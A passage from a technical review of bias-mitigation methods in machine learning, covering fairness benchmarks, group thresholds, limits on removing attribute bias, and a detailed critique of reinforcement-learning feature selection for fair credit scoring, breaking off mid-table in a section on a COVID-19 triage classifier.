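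All the methods got worse as S became more strongly correlated with the label. This is discouraging because the reporting already favored the methods. Reddy and colleagues gave each method's best result on each measure separately, but a bank using one of the methods would have to choose a single model.

### Tests on credit-card models

For decades, American lenders have run programmes to test for and reduce discrimination, but *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) says that remarkably little is known about how these programmes work in practice. The most useful public test is FinRegLab's study with researchers at Stanford. The researchers and several technology companies built models of credit-card default from a national credit bureau's records for 2009 to 2017, and the companies then recommended ways to make the models fairer.

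*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2022) describes the recommendations. Two responses suggested deleting the features that contributed most to the disparity, and one suggested new weights for the training examples. Three others used automated methods. The first changed the training objective to include a measure of the gap, as in the formula with λ. The second combined this with adversarial debiasing. The third tried many combinations of features and model settings without using S, and left a separate team to check which resulting models were fair.

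Deleting features made the models substantially less accurate and barely changed the disparity. The automated methods reduced the disparity more, with less loss of accuracy. Which of them worked best depended on the type of model and the measure of fairness.

FinRegLab's *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023) used training data on 312,715 people and main test data on 229,722, of whom 20% belonged to a minority. In the main test data, 22% of minority borrowers defaulted, compared with 13% of others. A second test set covered 337,737 people from areas with more minority residents, and 34% of minority borrowers and 19% of others in it defaulted. Blattner and colleagues report that the automated tools also worked well on new data.

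The differences in accuracy were small. FinRegLab's graph shows AUC from about 0.855 to 0.870. It shows fairness, measured by the ratio used in the four-fifths rule (the minority approval rate divided by the rate for everyone else), from about 0.72 to 0.80. A lender would give up about a point of AUC to gain several points on that ratio.

Deleting a few features probably failed because the models had hundreds, many of them correlated, so the remaining ones could substitute for those deleted. Starting with fewer features had mixed results. Most of FinRegLab's simple models, which used fewer features, had larger disparities than the complex ones, perhaps because each feature carried more weight. But in Gillis's mortgage exercise, using fewer features narrowed the gap. The number of features seems to matter less than which ones remain and how the model uses them.

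This is good evidence against simply deleting a handful of suspicious features, but not against feature selection in general, because one of the successful tools searched over features. Independent replication would help, since the companies sell tools of this kind and the researchers built one of the automated methods. FinRegLab also reports a concern that some fairer models may rely on odd weights that are hard to justify or that stop working when the economy changes.

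### Separate thresholds for each group

The last place to intervene is the decision itself. The lender can keep its model without retraining it and approve an applicant from group s if the score is at least tₛ, a threshold chosen for that group.

Suppose the lender in the unbroken-employment example approves everyone with five unbroken years. It then approves 80% of the good borrowers in A but 50% in B, and 40% of the bad borrowers in A but 10% in B. To satisfy equalized odds, it needs a pair of approval rates, one for good borrowers and one for bad, that it can reach in both groups.

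The most accurate such pair is a true positive rate of 61.5% and a false positive rate of 30.8%. In A, the lender would approve a random 10 of every 13 applicants with unbroken employment and nobody else. In B, it would approve everyone with unbroken employment and a random 3 of every 13 applicants with gaps. The share of correct decisions falls from 70% to 65.4%.

The lottery is hard to defend to someone who loses it. The lender would need it less with finer scores, but making true and false positive rates exactly equal across groups can still require some random decisions. Cruz and Hardt therefore allow a small gap, r. Their method chooses a decision rule for each group to minimise errors while keeping the difference in each rate at or below r. In one of their examples, allowing a gap of 5 percentage points made random decisions unnecessary.

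Researchers had long assumed that more sophisticated methods would beat separate thresholds. Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons had two faults. The comparisons usually required exact equality from thresholds while allowing other methods to leave a gap. They also used methods built on different underlying models, so a fairness method could look better just because it started from a more accurate model.

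Their solution to the second problem is called unprocessing. They take a model trained with a fairness method and choose new thresholds that maximise accuracy, ignoring fairness. This shows how good the model's underlying scores are. They then adjust the thresholds of the model with the best scores to each level of fairness they want to compare.

The researchers trained 1,000 models on each of the five census tasks, which had between 0.6 and 2.3 million records. For each task, they used 20 combinations of ordinary algorithms and fairness methods, with 50 settings of each. The protected attribute was race, divided into four groups. Further tests on two racial groups and on medical survey data brought the total to 11,000 models.

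On every task, the most accurate model with adjusted thresholds was at least as accurate as any other method at the same gap, within the margin of error. On the income task, that model's gap across the four groups was 38 percentage points before the adjustment.

In three of the five tasks, the best underlying scores came from a model built with a fairness method, which was CorrelationRemover in two tasks and a search over fairness constraints in the third. So a fairness method can sometimes help by producing better scores, even when its own trade-off is poor. Cruz and Hardt suggest that one possible reason is that some of these methods use more computing time.

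*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* nevertheless states that in-processing typically achieves the best trade-off. For tabular data, Cruz and Hardt's direct comparison is stronger evidence. It agrees with a theorem by Hardt and colleagues, which shows that if a model's scores are close to the best possible, adjusting its thresholds gives a classifier close to the best one that satisfies equalized odds.

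Cruz and Hardt's comparison did not cover images, text or adversarial debiasing, and it assumed the labels were correct. Thresholds also require the lender to know S for each applicant and to treat people with the same score differently, which may be unlawful. A lender that can use S only during training has to choose among the other methods. That may help explain why post-processing was the least popular kind of correction in the GitHub projects examined by *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025). Of those projects, 44.8% changed the training and 37.9% changed the data.

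### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Newer comparisons also find that simple baselines are hard to beat. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compared methods on seven datasets, averaging five runs of each. Ordinary training with carefully chosen settings was competitive with the specialised fairness methods and sometimes better, and no method won on every dataset. The benchmark selected the best ordinary model by one rule and the best corrected models by another, so small differences between the two types mean little.

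RandAug, which randomly alters the training images, improved both accuracy and fairness on several of these datasets, although it wasn't designed to reduce bias. Methods that add a fairness penalty to the training objective had marked trade-offs. A correction can also improve fairness by making performance worse for every group, as happened in an earlier computer vision study cited in *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025).

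*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) compared conventional bias corrections with methods that use a large language model to classify the records and try to reduce bias through the prompt's wording and examples. The conventional methods consistently did better on real tabular data.

Defrance and colleagues argue that no general leaderboard of methods can exist, because what counts as bias depends so much on the setting. They also complain that researchers often compare new methods with a small set of old ones, mostly from 2016 to 2019. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) adds that corrections to the data have lacked standard tools for evaluation. Beating an old reweighting scheme is therefore weak evidence for a reinforcement-learning method. Researchers should also compare it with a well-tuned ordinary model and, where the decision-maker may use S, with the same model using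 separate thresholds for each group.

### When the attribute almost determines the label

Some biases are too strong for any method that removes S from a model's internal representation. Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2023), in *Information-Theoretic Bounds on The Removal of Attribute-Specific Bias From Neural Networks*, proved a limit. If Z is the representation and Y is the label, then

I(Z; Y) ≤ I(Z; S) + H(Y | S)

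In words, what the representation reveals about the label cannot exceed what it still reveals about S plus the uncertainty about the label that remains once someone knows S. The result follows from a short chain:

I(Z; Y) ≤ I(Z; Y, S) = I(Z; S) + I(Z; Y | S) ≤ I(Z; S) + H(Y | S)

The first step holds because Z contains at least as much information about Y and S together as about Y alone. The equality splits that information into what Z contains about S and what it adds about Y once S is known. The last step holds because Z can't remove more uncertainty about Y than there is.

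If a method removes S completely, I(Z; S) is zero and the representation can hold at most H(Y | S) bits of information about Y. This limit hardly matters in the loyalty-card example. The old decisions contain 0.99 bits of uncertainty, and 0.93 remain once we know the group. The missing 0.07 bits are the lender's bias, which we want to remove anyway. But if the lender had approved 99% of group A and 1% of group B, only 0.08 of 1 bit would remain, and a model without S could learn almost nothing from the labels.

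Li and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The networks had to recognise blond hair, and the protected attribute was sex. They removed every blond man and every woman without blond hair from the training data, so that sex determined the label. They did the equivalent with income in the Adult data, then tried six methods for removing bias. The table gives accuracy on balanced test data and on only the people who break the pattern, such as blond men.

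| Test data | Ordinary network | Six removal methods |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, balanced | 66.1% | 63.2% to 66.8% |
| CelebA, exceptions only | 33.9% | 29.1% to 33.9% |
| Adult, balanced | 50.6% | 50.1% to 50.8% |
| Adult, exceptions only | 1.2% | 0.4% to 1.4% |

None of the methods helped much. On the Adult data, all the networks had in effect learned to predict sex instead of income. When Li and colleagues put some exceptions back into the training data, the methods began to work, but each needed a minimum number of them to do better than the ordinary network.

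A dataset with no exceptions is artificial, but real datasets can come close. In CelebA, 66% of the women have the label "heavy makeup", compared with 0.28% of the men. When exceptions are this rare, collecting more of them is likely to help more than improving the algorithm. Li and colleagues suggest that future methods could also draw on unlabelled data from elsewhere.

### Bias that moves into combinations

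Correcting features one at a time can also strengthen the bias in their combinations. Serrano, Dodge and Smith found this in language data in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, where the unwanted signals were single words. In SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, a model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The word "nobody" should not determine the answer, but of the training examples that contain it, 2,368 are contradictions and 13 are not.

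Serrano and colleagues looked for a weight for each example that would make every common word equally associated with every label. They required the weights to be positive and to add up to 1, and searched for those that minimised the sum, over all words and labels, of

(weighted share of the label among examples with the word − 1 / number of labels)²

For SNLI this meant balancing 3,866 words at once. They then measured the remaining imbalance for single words and for 200 randomly chosen pairs of neighbouring words. Lower numbers in the table mean less imbalance. QNLI is another language-inference dataset, and QQP contains pairs of questions that may be duplicates.

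| Dataset | Single words, before | Single words, after | Word pairs, before | Word pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| QNLI | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| QQP | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |

The procedure reduced the imbalance for single words in all three datasets but increased it for word pairs, more than doubling it in SNLI. On a fourth dataset, which had little imbalance to begin with, the procedure increased the imbalance even for single words.

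A possible reason can be seen with the word "nobody". To balance that word alone, each of the 13 exceptions would have to count about 364 times as much as each contradiction. Any word pair in one of those 13 examples would then appear to strongly predict that example's label.

The models stayed biased too. Serrano and colleagues compared each model's accuracy on examples where a word had its usual label with its accuracy on the exceptions. Reweighting weakened the evidence of bias, but that evidence remained very strong for SNLI and QQP. Smaller networks trained from scratch were also biased, so pretraining text can't fully explain the bias. These tests detect bias but don't measure its size, and Serrano and colleagues did not prove that the word pairs caused it. The models may also have seen too few different exceptions to learn from, however much weight each one had.

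The same thing could happen to a lender that reweights its data by sex and by race separately, although words are not protected attributes and a dataset about people usually has far fewer features to balance. Sex and race could each look balanced while the weights made the data worse for black women, so the lender should also measure the gaps for combined groups.

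## Reinforcement learning that chooses which features to use

A program that adds features one at a time can miss a pair that helps only when used together. A reinforcement-learning agent can learn to choose a feature that brings no immediate improvement but helps once another is added. Researchers have used such agents to choose features since at least 2010, mostly to make predictions more accurate. In *A Multi-Component Reward Function with Policy Gradient for Automated Feature Selection*, Khadka and Paudel (2025) also tried to make predictions fairer by penalising the agent for choosing features linked to protected attributes.

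### Feature selection as a sequence of decisions

*Feature Selection as a One-Player Game* (Gaudel and Sebag, 2010) describes feature selection as a Markov decision process, a series of decisions in which the next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. The state is the list of features chosen so far. An action adds a feature or ends the episode. The program then trains a model on the chosen features, and the agent's reward depends on the model's accuracy. Later designs often let the agent drop features too, or give it a reward after every step.

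The best policy is easy to write down. Let V(F) be the lowest error that the agent can still reach from list F. If F is finished, V(F) is the error of the model trained on it. Otherwise,

V(F) = the lowest V(F + f) among all available actions f

where F + f is the list after the action. An agent that knew every V could always choose the action with the lowest value, and it would end with the best possible list. But every feature is either in or out, so the 158 features in Khadka and Paudel's credit data make 2¹⁵⁸ lists, or about 3.7 × 10⁴⁷. Their limit of 8 to 20 features still leaves about 10²⁵. A computer that tested a million lists per second would need roughly 400 billion years.

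The agent has to estimate the value of each step from a tiny sample of feature lists. Suppose the reward is the change in AUC after each step, and two features raise the AUC from 0.5 to 1 together but do nothing alone. Once the agent has tried both, Q-learning gives the second step a value of 0.5. With γ = 0.9, the value of the first step eventually rises to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the agent learns to take it.

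But the agent can only learn this after trying the pair, and 158 features make 12,403 pairs. If neither feature helps alone, the agent has nothing to guide it to the right pair. Random guessing can still find the pair, since about one in 65 random lists of 20 features contains it.

Gaudel and Sebag approximated the best policy with a method called FUSE, which borrows its search technique from programs that play Go. In its basic form, the technique chooses the feature with the highest value of

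average past reward + √(c × ln T / t)

where T is how often the agent has reached the current list, t is how often it has chosen that feature there, and c is a constant. The second part favours features that the agent has rarely tried. To keep each trial cheap, the reward is the AUC of a simple nearest-neighbour model, measured on a small sample of the data.

They tested it on Madelon, an artificial dataset with 500 features, in which the label depends on a combination of five. The most successful version ranked each feature by the average reward of the lists that contained it. Its error was 6.5%, close to the best published result of 6.22%. A variant that averaged over random lists, without learning, reached the same error but needed about ten times as many lists. On an easier dataset about colon cancer, all the methods, including conventional ones, did about equally well.

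### Agents rewarded for accuracy alone

*Feature Selection Using Reinforcement Learning* (Rasoul, Adewole and Akakpo, 2021) rewards an agent with the change in accuracy after each added feature. If later rewards count in full, these changes add up to the final accuracy minus the starting accuracy, so an episode that runs until every feature is added, as theirs normally do, earns the same total in any order. The useful information is each feature's average reward, which the method uses to rank the features. Rasoul and colleagues reported accuracies of 74% to 86% on three small datasets, but acknowledged that they could not directly compare their chosen features with those of other methods.

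Other designs mostly change the number of agents or adjust the reward. *AutoFS* (2020) assigns a separate agent to each feature. *Simplifying Reinforced Feature Selection via Restructured Choice Strategy of Single Agent* (2020) has one agent go through the features in turn, and its reward also accounts for redundancy. *Comprehend, Divide, and Conquer* (Qiao, 2025) arranges the agents in a hierarchy to reduce how many it needs. *Enhancing Classification Performance via Reinforcement Learning for Feature Selection* (2024) doubles the reward when accuracy exceeds 70% and subtracts a penalty if the agent chooses every feature or none.

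A reward for accuracy gives the agent no reason to avoid protected attributes. *Adaptive feature selection for credit scoring models* (SeifElnasr, Omar and Mesbah, 2026) used Q-learning to choose among 17 features of a lender's clients to predict which of eight credit limits each client was eligible for. The best set consisted of age, income, marital status and gender. American credit law protects all of these except income.

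SeifElnasr and colleagues report an accuracy of 62.8% for this list, compared with 60.3% for the best conventional method and 50.9% for greedy forward selection, which always adds the feature with the largest immediate gain. These accuracies may be too high, because some of the test records may have been artificial. The lender's data had 24,533 records, and the researchers say they added artificial records only to the training data, but they also describe having 50,000 records after this step and using 10,000 of them for testing.

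The timings are also odd. Forward selection took 120 minutes and Q-learning took 60, even though forward selection needs only 153 rounds of training and testing to rank all 17 features, while Q-learning ran for 100 episodes that each needed several rounds.

A broader test gave reinforcement learning worse results. Memar, Wang and Agah (2026), in *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?*, had a language model choose features from their names and summary statistics. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on the reward

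performance − 0.01 × share of features kept

The model proposed four lists at a time, and training made the ones with above-average rewards more probable. Memar and colleagues trained it on ten datasets and tested it on six others.

| Method | Average AUC, three classification datasets | Average R², three regression datasets |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.909 | 0.701 |
| Ranking by a boosted-tree model | 0.897 | 0.689 |
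| Language model, before training | 0.819 | 0.571 |
| Language model, after training | 0.799 | 0.596 |

R² measures how much of the variation in a numerical outcome a model explains. Training slightly improved the regression results but made the classification results worse, and a second training run did no better overall. The language model kept only about a third of the features, while the tree ranking in the table kept about half. But conventional methods generally still did better than the language model when Memar and colleagues limited them to a third of the features and gave them only the training data.

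Simple methods also do well against other conventional ones. *SelectArena* (Schäfer, Matus and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 methods, none of them based on reinforcement learning, on 71 real datasets. Rankings from tree-based models did well, and so did the F-test, which checks how strongly each feature alone is related to the outcome. Greedy searches came near the bottom, partly because the benchmark stopped any search that reached one hour and completed its list of features at random. A reinforcement-learning method that beats forward selection, which is a greedy search, has therefore not beaten a strong competitor.

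### A reward with penalties for bias

Khadka and Paudel's agent adds or drops one feature at a time. After each step, the program trains a model to predict loan default from the current list, and then calculates

reward = AUC − direct penalty − indirect penalty − size penalty + bonus

The paper calls this model a decision tree in some places and a random forest in others.

| Term | Amount | When it applies |
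|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0 to 1 | Every list with at least one feature |
| Direct penalty | ψ, for example 8 | For each sensitive feature on the list |
| Indirect penalty | λ × correlation / distance, with λ for example 3 | For each listed feature linked to a sensitive one |
| Size penalty | ξ per feature | Below the minimum of 8 features or above the maximum of 20 |
| Bonus | ρ per feature | For features the designers prefer |

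The sensitive features were age, gender and marital status. The preferred ones were total income, credit amount and annuity amount (the size of the regular repayments). To find indirect links, the program draws a graph that connects correlated features, then checks whether a path leads from each feature on the list to a sensitive one. Khadka and Paudel describe these paths as an approximation of causal influence, but a correlation cannot show which feature affects the other.

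The paper illustrates the penalties with a separate bias score, which uses λ / distance without the correlation. In its example, age and gender are sensitive, and the model uses age, education and income. Age scores 8 because it is sensitive itself. Education is linked to age at a distance of 1.5, so it scores 3 / 1.5 = 2. Income has no link and scores 0, so the total is 10.

If the reward uses the same constants, a penalty of 2 outweighs any possible gain in AUC, because a perfect ranking scores only 0.5 higher than a random one. The agent would always do better by leaving out education, however well education predicted default. Multiplying the penalty by the correlation does not necessarily help, since a correlation of 0.3 would still give a penalty of 0.6.

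So with these numbers the reward would ban the linked features, though Khadka and Paudel describe it as balancing accuracy against fairness. Leaving the correlation aside, an extra 0.01 of AUC would justify using education only if its distance from age were more than 300. To balance the two goals, the penalties would have to be about as small as the gains from individual features. Khadka and Paudel offer the constants as examples and may have trained the agent with others.

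A ban would not need reinforcement learning either. If the graph covers all 158 features, each feature's penalty does not depend on which others are on the list. A short program could calculate every penalty once, delete the heavily penalised features and search the rest for the set with the highest AUC.

### Ambiguities in the penalties

The printed reward equation subtracts the direct penalty but adds the indirect and size penalties, so an agent trained on it would get a higher reward for choosing proxies and breaking the size limits. The equation probably contains a sign error, because the pseudocode subtracts all the penalties and the indirect penalty fell during training. But correlations can be negative, and if the code does not use absolute values, subtracting a negative penalty would reward the agent for choosing a proxy.

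A more serious ambiguity is whether the graph contains only the chosen features or all the features under consideration. Khadka and Paudel say both in different places. The indirect penalty applies only if the sensitive feature is in the graph. If the graph contains only the chosen features, the penalty on education would disappear once the agent dropped age, although education would reveal as much about age as before. The method would then amount to feature exclusion, which it was designed to improve on.

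The distance is also unclear. The paper calls it the Euclidean distance between two points, but does not define the points. One natural choice is to treat each feature as a column of numbers, put all the columns on the same scale, and measure the distance between them. For n records and a correlation of r, that distance is

√(2n(1 − r))

With the 742,935 records in the credit data and a correlation of 0.5, the distance is about 862. The penalty λ / distance would then be only 0.003, compared with 2 in the worked example, so the same constants could make the penalty overwhelming or almost irrelevant. Using this distance would also penalize equally strong proxies differently. A feature with a correlation of −0.9 would get less than a quarter of the penalty of one with a correlation of 0.9.

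### How REINFORCE trains the agent

The agent's policy is a neural network. Its input is a row of 158 ones and zeros that records which features are on the list. Its output is 316 probabilities, one for adding each feature and one for dropping it. Khadka and Paudel trained it with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm. After each episode, the algorithm changes the network's parameters, θ, as follows:

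new θ = old θ + α × sum over all steps of [G × ∇ log π(action | state)]

Here π(action | state) is the probability the network gave to the action it took, G is the reward credited to that action, and α sets the size of the change. The term ∇ log π is the change in the parameters that increases the logarithm of that probability fastest.

The logarithm corrects for how often the agent tries each action. Because ∇ log π equals ∇π / π, the average update for a single step is

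sum over actions of [π × G × ∇π / π] = sum over actions of [G × ∇π]

The right-hand side is the direction that increases the expected reward fastest, so it doesn't matter that a random forest has no smooth formula to differentiate.

Suppose the network has only two actions, adding income, with a probability of 20%, and adding something else, with a probability of 80%. It adds income and receives a reward of 2, and α is 0.1. If training could adjust the two actions' scores directly, it would raise the score for income by 0.1 × 2 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.16 and lower the other by the same amount. The probability of adding income would rise to about 26%. With a reward of −2, it would fall to about 15%.

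How G is defined determines whether the agent can plan. If G includes later rewards, a step that brings no immediate gain can still get credit for the gains that follow. The pseudocode calculates G this way, but the text sets it equal to the immediate reward. With the text's definition, the agent gets no credit for adding the first of two features that help only when used together, and the method loses the main advantage of treating feature selection as a sequence.

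### The data and the selected features

Khadka and Paudel used public data from the lender Home Credit, with 742,935 records and 158 features. Kelley and colleagues, in the study of gender bias described earlier, used data on more than 300,000 Home Credit borrowers. The larger number of records suggests that some borrowers appear more than once, perhaps once for each month of an account. If the same person's records were in both the training and validation data, the model could partly recognise individuals, which would inflate its AUC. Khadka and Paudel do not explain how they split the data.

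They also replaced missing values with a fixed placeholder number. This can distort the correlations used for the indirect penalty, because two features that are missing for the same people will look related even if their real values are not.

The paper counts eight selected features but names only seven:

- the month of an account balance
- the currency of the credit
- the amount of credit
- total income
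- a rating of the region where the client lives
- whether the client lives and works in different cities
- the number of purchases on a credit card

The agent selected none of the three sensitive features. It received a bonus for choosing income and the amount of credit, so their selection is weak evidence of what it discovered.

The regional rating is a more doubtful choice, because where people live can be a proxy for race. Khadka and Paudel did not list race as a sensitive feature in the experiment, so the penalties could not have detected a link between region and race. Their introduction warns that income can act as a proxy for sensitive attributes, yet the agent is rewarded for choosing it. Using income may well be justified, since it affects whether someone can repay a loan, but then the designers have decided that income is acceptable, and the agent has not solved the proxy problem.

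### The reported results

Khadka and Paudel report that their model ranked borrowers more accurately than a random forest and a logistic regression, and had the lowest bias score. They conclude that reducing bias need not reduce accuracy.

The comparison of bias scores is close to circular. The score counts the same direct and indirect links that the agent's reward penalised, while the other two models trained without that penalty. The score also adds up over features, so a model that uses more features tends to score higher even if its decisions are no less fair. A random forest trained without the sensitive features or any feature linked to them would score zero.

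It is also puzzling that the logistic regression baseline had a higher bias score than the random forest baseline, because the score depends only on which features a model uses. Either the two models used different features or the researchers calculated the two scores differently, and the paper does not say which.

The most important missing result is how the models treated different groups. The paper reports no approval rates, true positive rates or false positive rates for men and women, older and younger borrowers, or married and single people. These would have been easy to calculate, because the data includes age, gender and marital status. Another study of feature selection, *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026), does measure bias, using the equal opportunity gap.

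These figures are needed even when the bias score is low. In Reid and O'Callaghan's hiring simulation, deleting gender left women worse off, yet with Khadka and Paudel's constants it would have improved the bias score by 8 points. None of the penalties in the reward depends on anyone's predicted risk, so the agent cannot learn that a sensitive feature was correcting for another bias.

The accuracy result is more plausible, since removing irrelevant features can help a model. But the program tested many lists on the same validation data and kept the best one. Some lists will score well by chance, so the best list's AUC is likely to be too high unless the researchers measure it again on new data. They describe the improvement as out-of-sample but mention no separate test set.

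The training graphs show that the agent learned to increase its reward, but not how much of the increase came from better predictions, lower penalties or simply choosing the preferred features. By the late phase, the total reward per episode had reached roughly 30 to 45. The AUC contributes at most 1 per step, so these totals require either at least 30 steps per episode or large bonuses. The paper reports neither the number of steps nor the size of the bonuses.

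### Proxies the graph would miss

Because the indirect penalty uses Pearson correlation, it would miss a pair of features that reveal gender only in combination. *Information Theoretic Measures for Fairness-aware Feature Selection* (2021) avoids this problem by scoring groups of features together. Khadka and Paudel acknowledge that their approach may be insufficient when the relationships among features are complex or highly nonlinear, which is a major limitation for a method meant to deal with hidden dependencies.

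The graph can also penalise harmless features. Suppose a lender's points score is the sum of a person's age and a measure of savings that is unrelated to age. The points score is correlated with both, so a path leads from savings to age. The reward would cancel this penalty by multiplying it by the correlation between savings and age, which is zero, but the bias score would still count it. If even a weak correlation creates a link, nearly every feature in a real dataset will be linked to every other. Khadka and Paudel refer to strong correlations but don't give a threshold.

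### Whether the agent is needed

After training, the lender needs only one list of features, not a policy that can choose many lists. The agent is therefore a way of searching for that list, and it is natural to compare it with simpler searches that use the same reward. Khadka and Paudel say that their method avoids relying on greedy search, but they don't compare the two.

A greedy search would have been practical. It would test 158 features in the first round, 157 in the second, and so on, for a total of 2,970 lists to reach the maximum of 20 features. The agent trained for more than 600 episodes. If each episode started from an empty list and added at least eight features, the agent tested more than 4,800 lists, though some may have been repeats. *Stochastic Sequential Search in Very-High-Dimensional Feature Selection* (2026) applied a step-by-step search to a dataset with 10,105 features,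 using a measure of quality that takes less computation than retraining a model.

Khadka and Paudel include a random baseline in their graph of rewards, and the agent ends above it. But they describe the baseline only as a reference for selection without optimisation. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) distinguishes random sampling, which draws one candidate and uses it, from random search, which draws many and keeps the best. The missing details matter because beating an average random list is much easier than beating the best of several thousand.

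Research on neural architecture search, which automates the design of neural networks, shows that reinforcement learning may or may not outperform random search. Li (2019) found in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* that random search did at least as well as a leading method on two standard tasks. In *Improving the sample-efficiency of neural architecture search with reinforcement learning* (2021), the best network found by the reinforcement learning algorithm REINFORCE had an error of 13.7% on a set of images, compared with 19.4% for the best from an untrained agent. A newer algorithm, PPO, reduced the error to 10.0%. According to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), random search has done poorly in some large and varied search spaces but remains a recommended baseline.

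### A fairer test

A convincing test would divide the borrowers into three groups, keeping all of each person's records in the same group. The program would train its models on the first group, calculate rewards on the second, and use the third only once, for the final results. Greedy search and random search would use the same reward as the agent and could test as many feature lists. Another useful baseline would delete the sensitive features and those strongly linked to them, then rank the rest with a tree-based model. Because REINFORCE is noisy, the researchers should also repeat the experiment several times.

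The researchers should compare the final models on their approval and error rates for each group, and on how well another model can predict the sensitive features from each list of features. To test for hidden dependencies directly, they could add two artificial features that reveal gender only in combination. A method that works should drop at least one of them. Retraining the agent with one penalty removed at a time would show which parts of the reward matter.

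The reward could also include the measured gap between groups instead of a penalty based on correlations, since REINFORCE does not need a smooth reward. Khadka and Paudel suggest a different change: building the fairness constraints directly into the optimisation instead of spreading them over several parts of the reward. They also say that only validation with real data can establish whether the method is useful in practice. The 2026 studies by SeifElnasr and Memar and their colleagues do not provide this validation, because neither included fairness in the reward.

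The agent would have to beat the simple alternative of training the same kind of model many times and keeping one of the fairer versions. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) found that repeated training produced models that differed fairly widely in disparate impact but only slightly in accuracy. It also provides a rule for stopping when further retraining is unlikely to bring much improvement. A lender could try this before building an agent, without having to decide in advance which features are suspicious.

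## Reinforcement learning that weights correct predictions by group

An agent can also make the predictions itself instead of choosing features for another model. The state is a person's record, the action is a predicted label, and the reward depends on whether the label is right. To reduce bias, the designer gives larger rewards for correct predictions about smaller groups. Training requires S to calculate the reward, but the finished classifier does not use it.

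Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic fairness and bias mitigation for clinical machine learning*, trained such an agent to predict which patients arriving at British emergency departments had COVID-19. It used blood tests and vital signs that staff routinely collect in the first hour. The researchers wanted equal error rates across ethnic groups and across hospitals, and the inputs included neither a patient's ethnicity nor their hospital. But the records still contained information about the hospital. When they plotted the positive cases so that similar patients lay close together, one cluster contained only patients from Oxford.

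### The reward

A correct prediction earns an amount that depends on the patient's group, m. A wrong one costs an amount that depends on the patient's true label, k:

reward = +λₘ if the prediction is correct, −λₖ if it is wrong

λₘ = (1/nₘ) / √(sum of 1/n² over all groups)

Here nₘ is the number of training patients in group m. The formula for λₖ is the same but uses the number of patients with each label instead of the group sizes. The square root only puts the rewards on a scale from 0 to 1.

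In *Mitigating Machine Learning Bias Between High Income and Low-Middle Income Countries*, Yang, Clifton and colleagues (2024) used the same method with a fifth hospital, in Ho Chi Minh City. The paper lists the number of training patients from each hospital, so we can work out the rewards.

| Hospital | Training patients | Reward for a correct prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth | 22,737 | 0.026 |
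| Oxford | 11,676 | 0.050 |
| Birmingham | 6,175 | 0.095 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | 1,092 | 0.539 |
| Bedfordshire | 705 | 0.835 |

The reward for a correct prediction is 32 times as large for a Bedfordshire patient as for a Portsmouth patient. Of all these patients, 2,912 had COVID-19 and 39,473 did not, so the penalty is 0.997 for a missed case and 0.074 for a false alarm.

### How the agent learns

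The method is a form of deep Q-learning. Training repeats these steps:

1. The program shuffles the patients and gives the agent the first record.
2. A neural network estimates Q, the expected total reward, for each of the two answers. The agent gives the answer with the higher Q or, some of the time, a random one. The share of random answers falls from 100% to 1% over 120,000 training steps.
3. The program calculates the reward and stores the record, the answer, the reward and the next record in a memory.
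4. It draws a random batch from the memory and calculates a target for each stored answer, which is the reward plus 0.1 times the best Q for the next patient.
5. It adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between Q and the target, then moves on to the next patient.

An episode ends when the agent has seen all the patients or when it misses a case of COVID-19, the rarer label. After a missed case, the target is the penalty alone, with nothing added for later patients.

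The network is a "duelling double" Q-network, where "duelling" means that it splits into two branches after its hidden layer. One branch estimates the reward to expect from this patient in general, and the other estimates how much better or worse each answer is. Adding the two branches' estimates gives Q, after a small correction that does not change which answer ranks higher. This lets the network learn about a patient's record from either answer.

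Ordinary Q-learning tends to overestimate values because it picks the highest of several noisy estimates and treats it as correct. Double Q-learning reduces this overestimation by using two copies of the network to compute the target, one to pick the best answer and the other to estimate that answer's value. The pseudocode in Yang's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Clinical Machine Learning*, makes the two copies identical after every update, which would cancel the benefit, though the actual code may differ.

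Each patient is in effect a separate decision, because the agent's answer has no effect on who the next patient is. Ending the episode when the agent misses a case is meant to connect the decisions, since the agent loses all later rewards, but the discount factor of 0.1 makes those rewards almost worthless. With the rewards in the table, even a perfect agent would receive an average of only 0.069 per patient, so the later rewards are worth about 0.008 when the agent misses a case. The direct penalty is 0.997, so losing them increases the total penalty by less than 1%.

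### Results across UK hospitals

In one experiment, Yang and colleagues tried to equalise error rates across four hospital groups. They used 58,339 records for training and validation and 14,585 for testing, of which 1,056 were positive. They set each model's cut-off to detect about 90% of COVID-19 cases. To compare more than two groups, they calculated the standard deviations of the groups' true positive rates and false positive rates. The table lists these standard deviations as spreads, and a spread of zero means equal rates. Specificity is the share of patients without COVID-19 whom the model correctly clears. XGBoost is a form of gradient boosting.

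| Model | True positive spread | False positive spread | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL with group reward | 0.010 | 0.040 | 62.2% | 0.879 |
| RL without group reward | 0.035 | 0.063 | 55.3% | 0.855 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.022 | 0.045 | 64.2% | 0.882 |
| Plain network | 0.022 | 0.065 | 67.6% | 0.891 |
| Network weighted by hospital | 0.033 | 0.055 | 68.6% | 0.894 |
| XGBoost | 0.024 | 0.057 | 72.0% | 0.900 |
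| XGBoost weighted by hospital | 0.014 | 0.057 | 68.1% | 0.901 |

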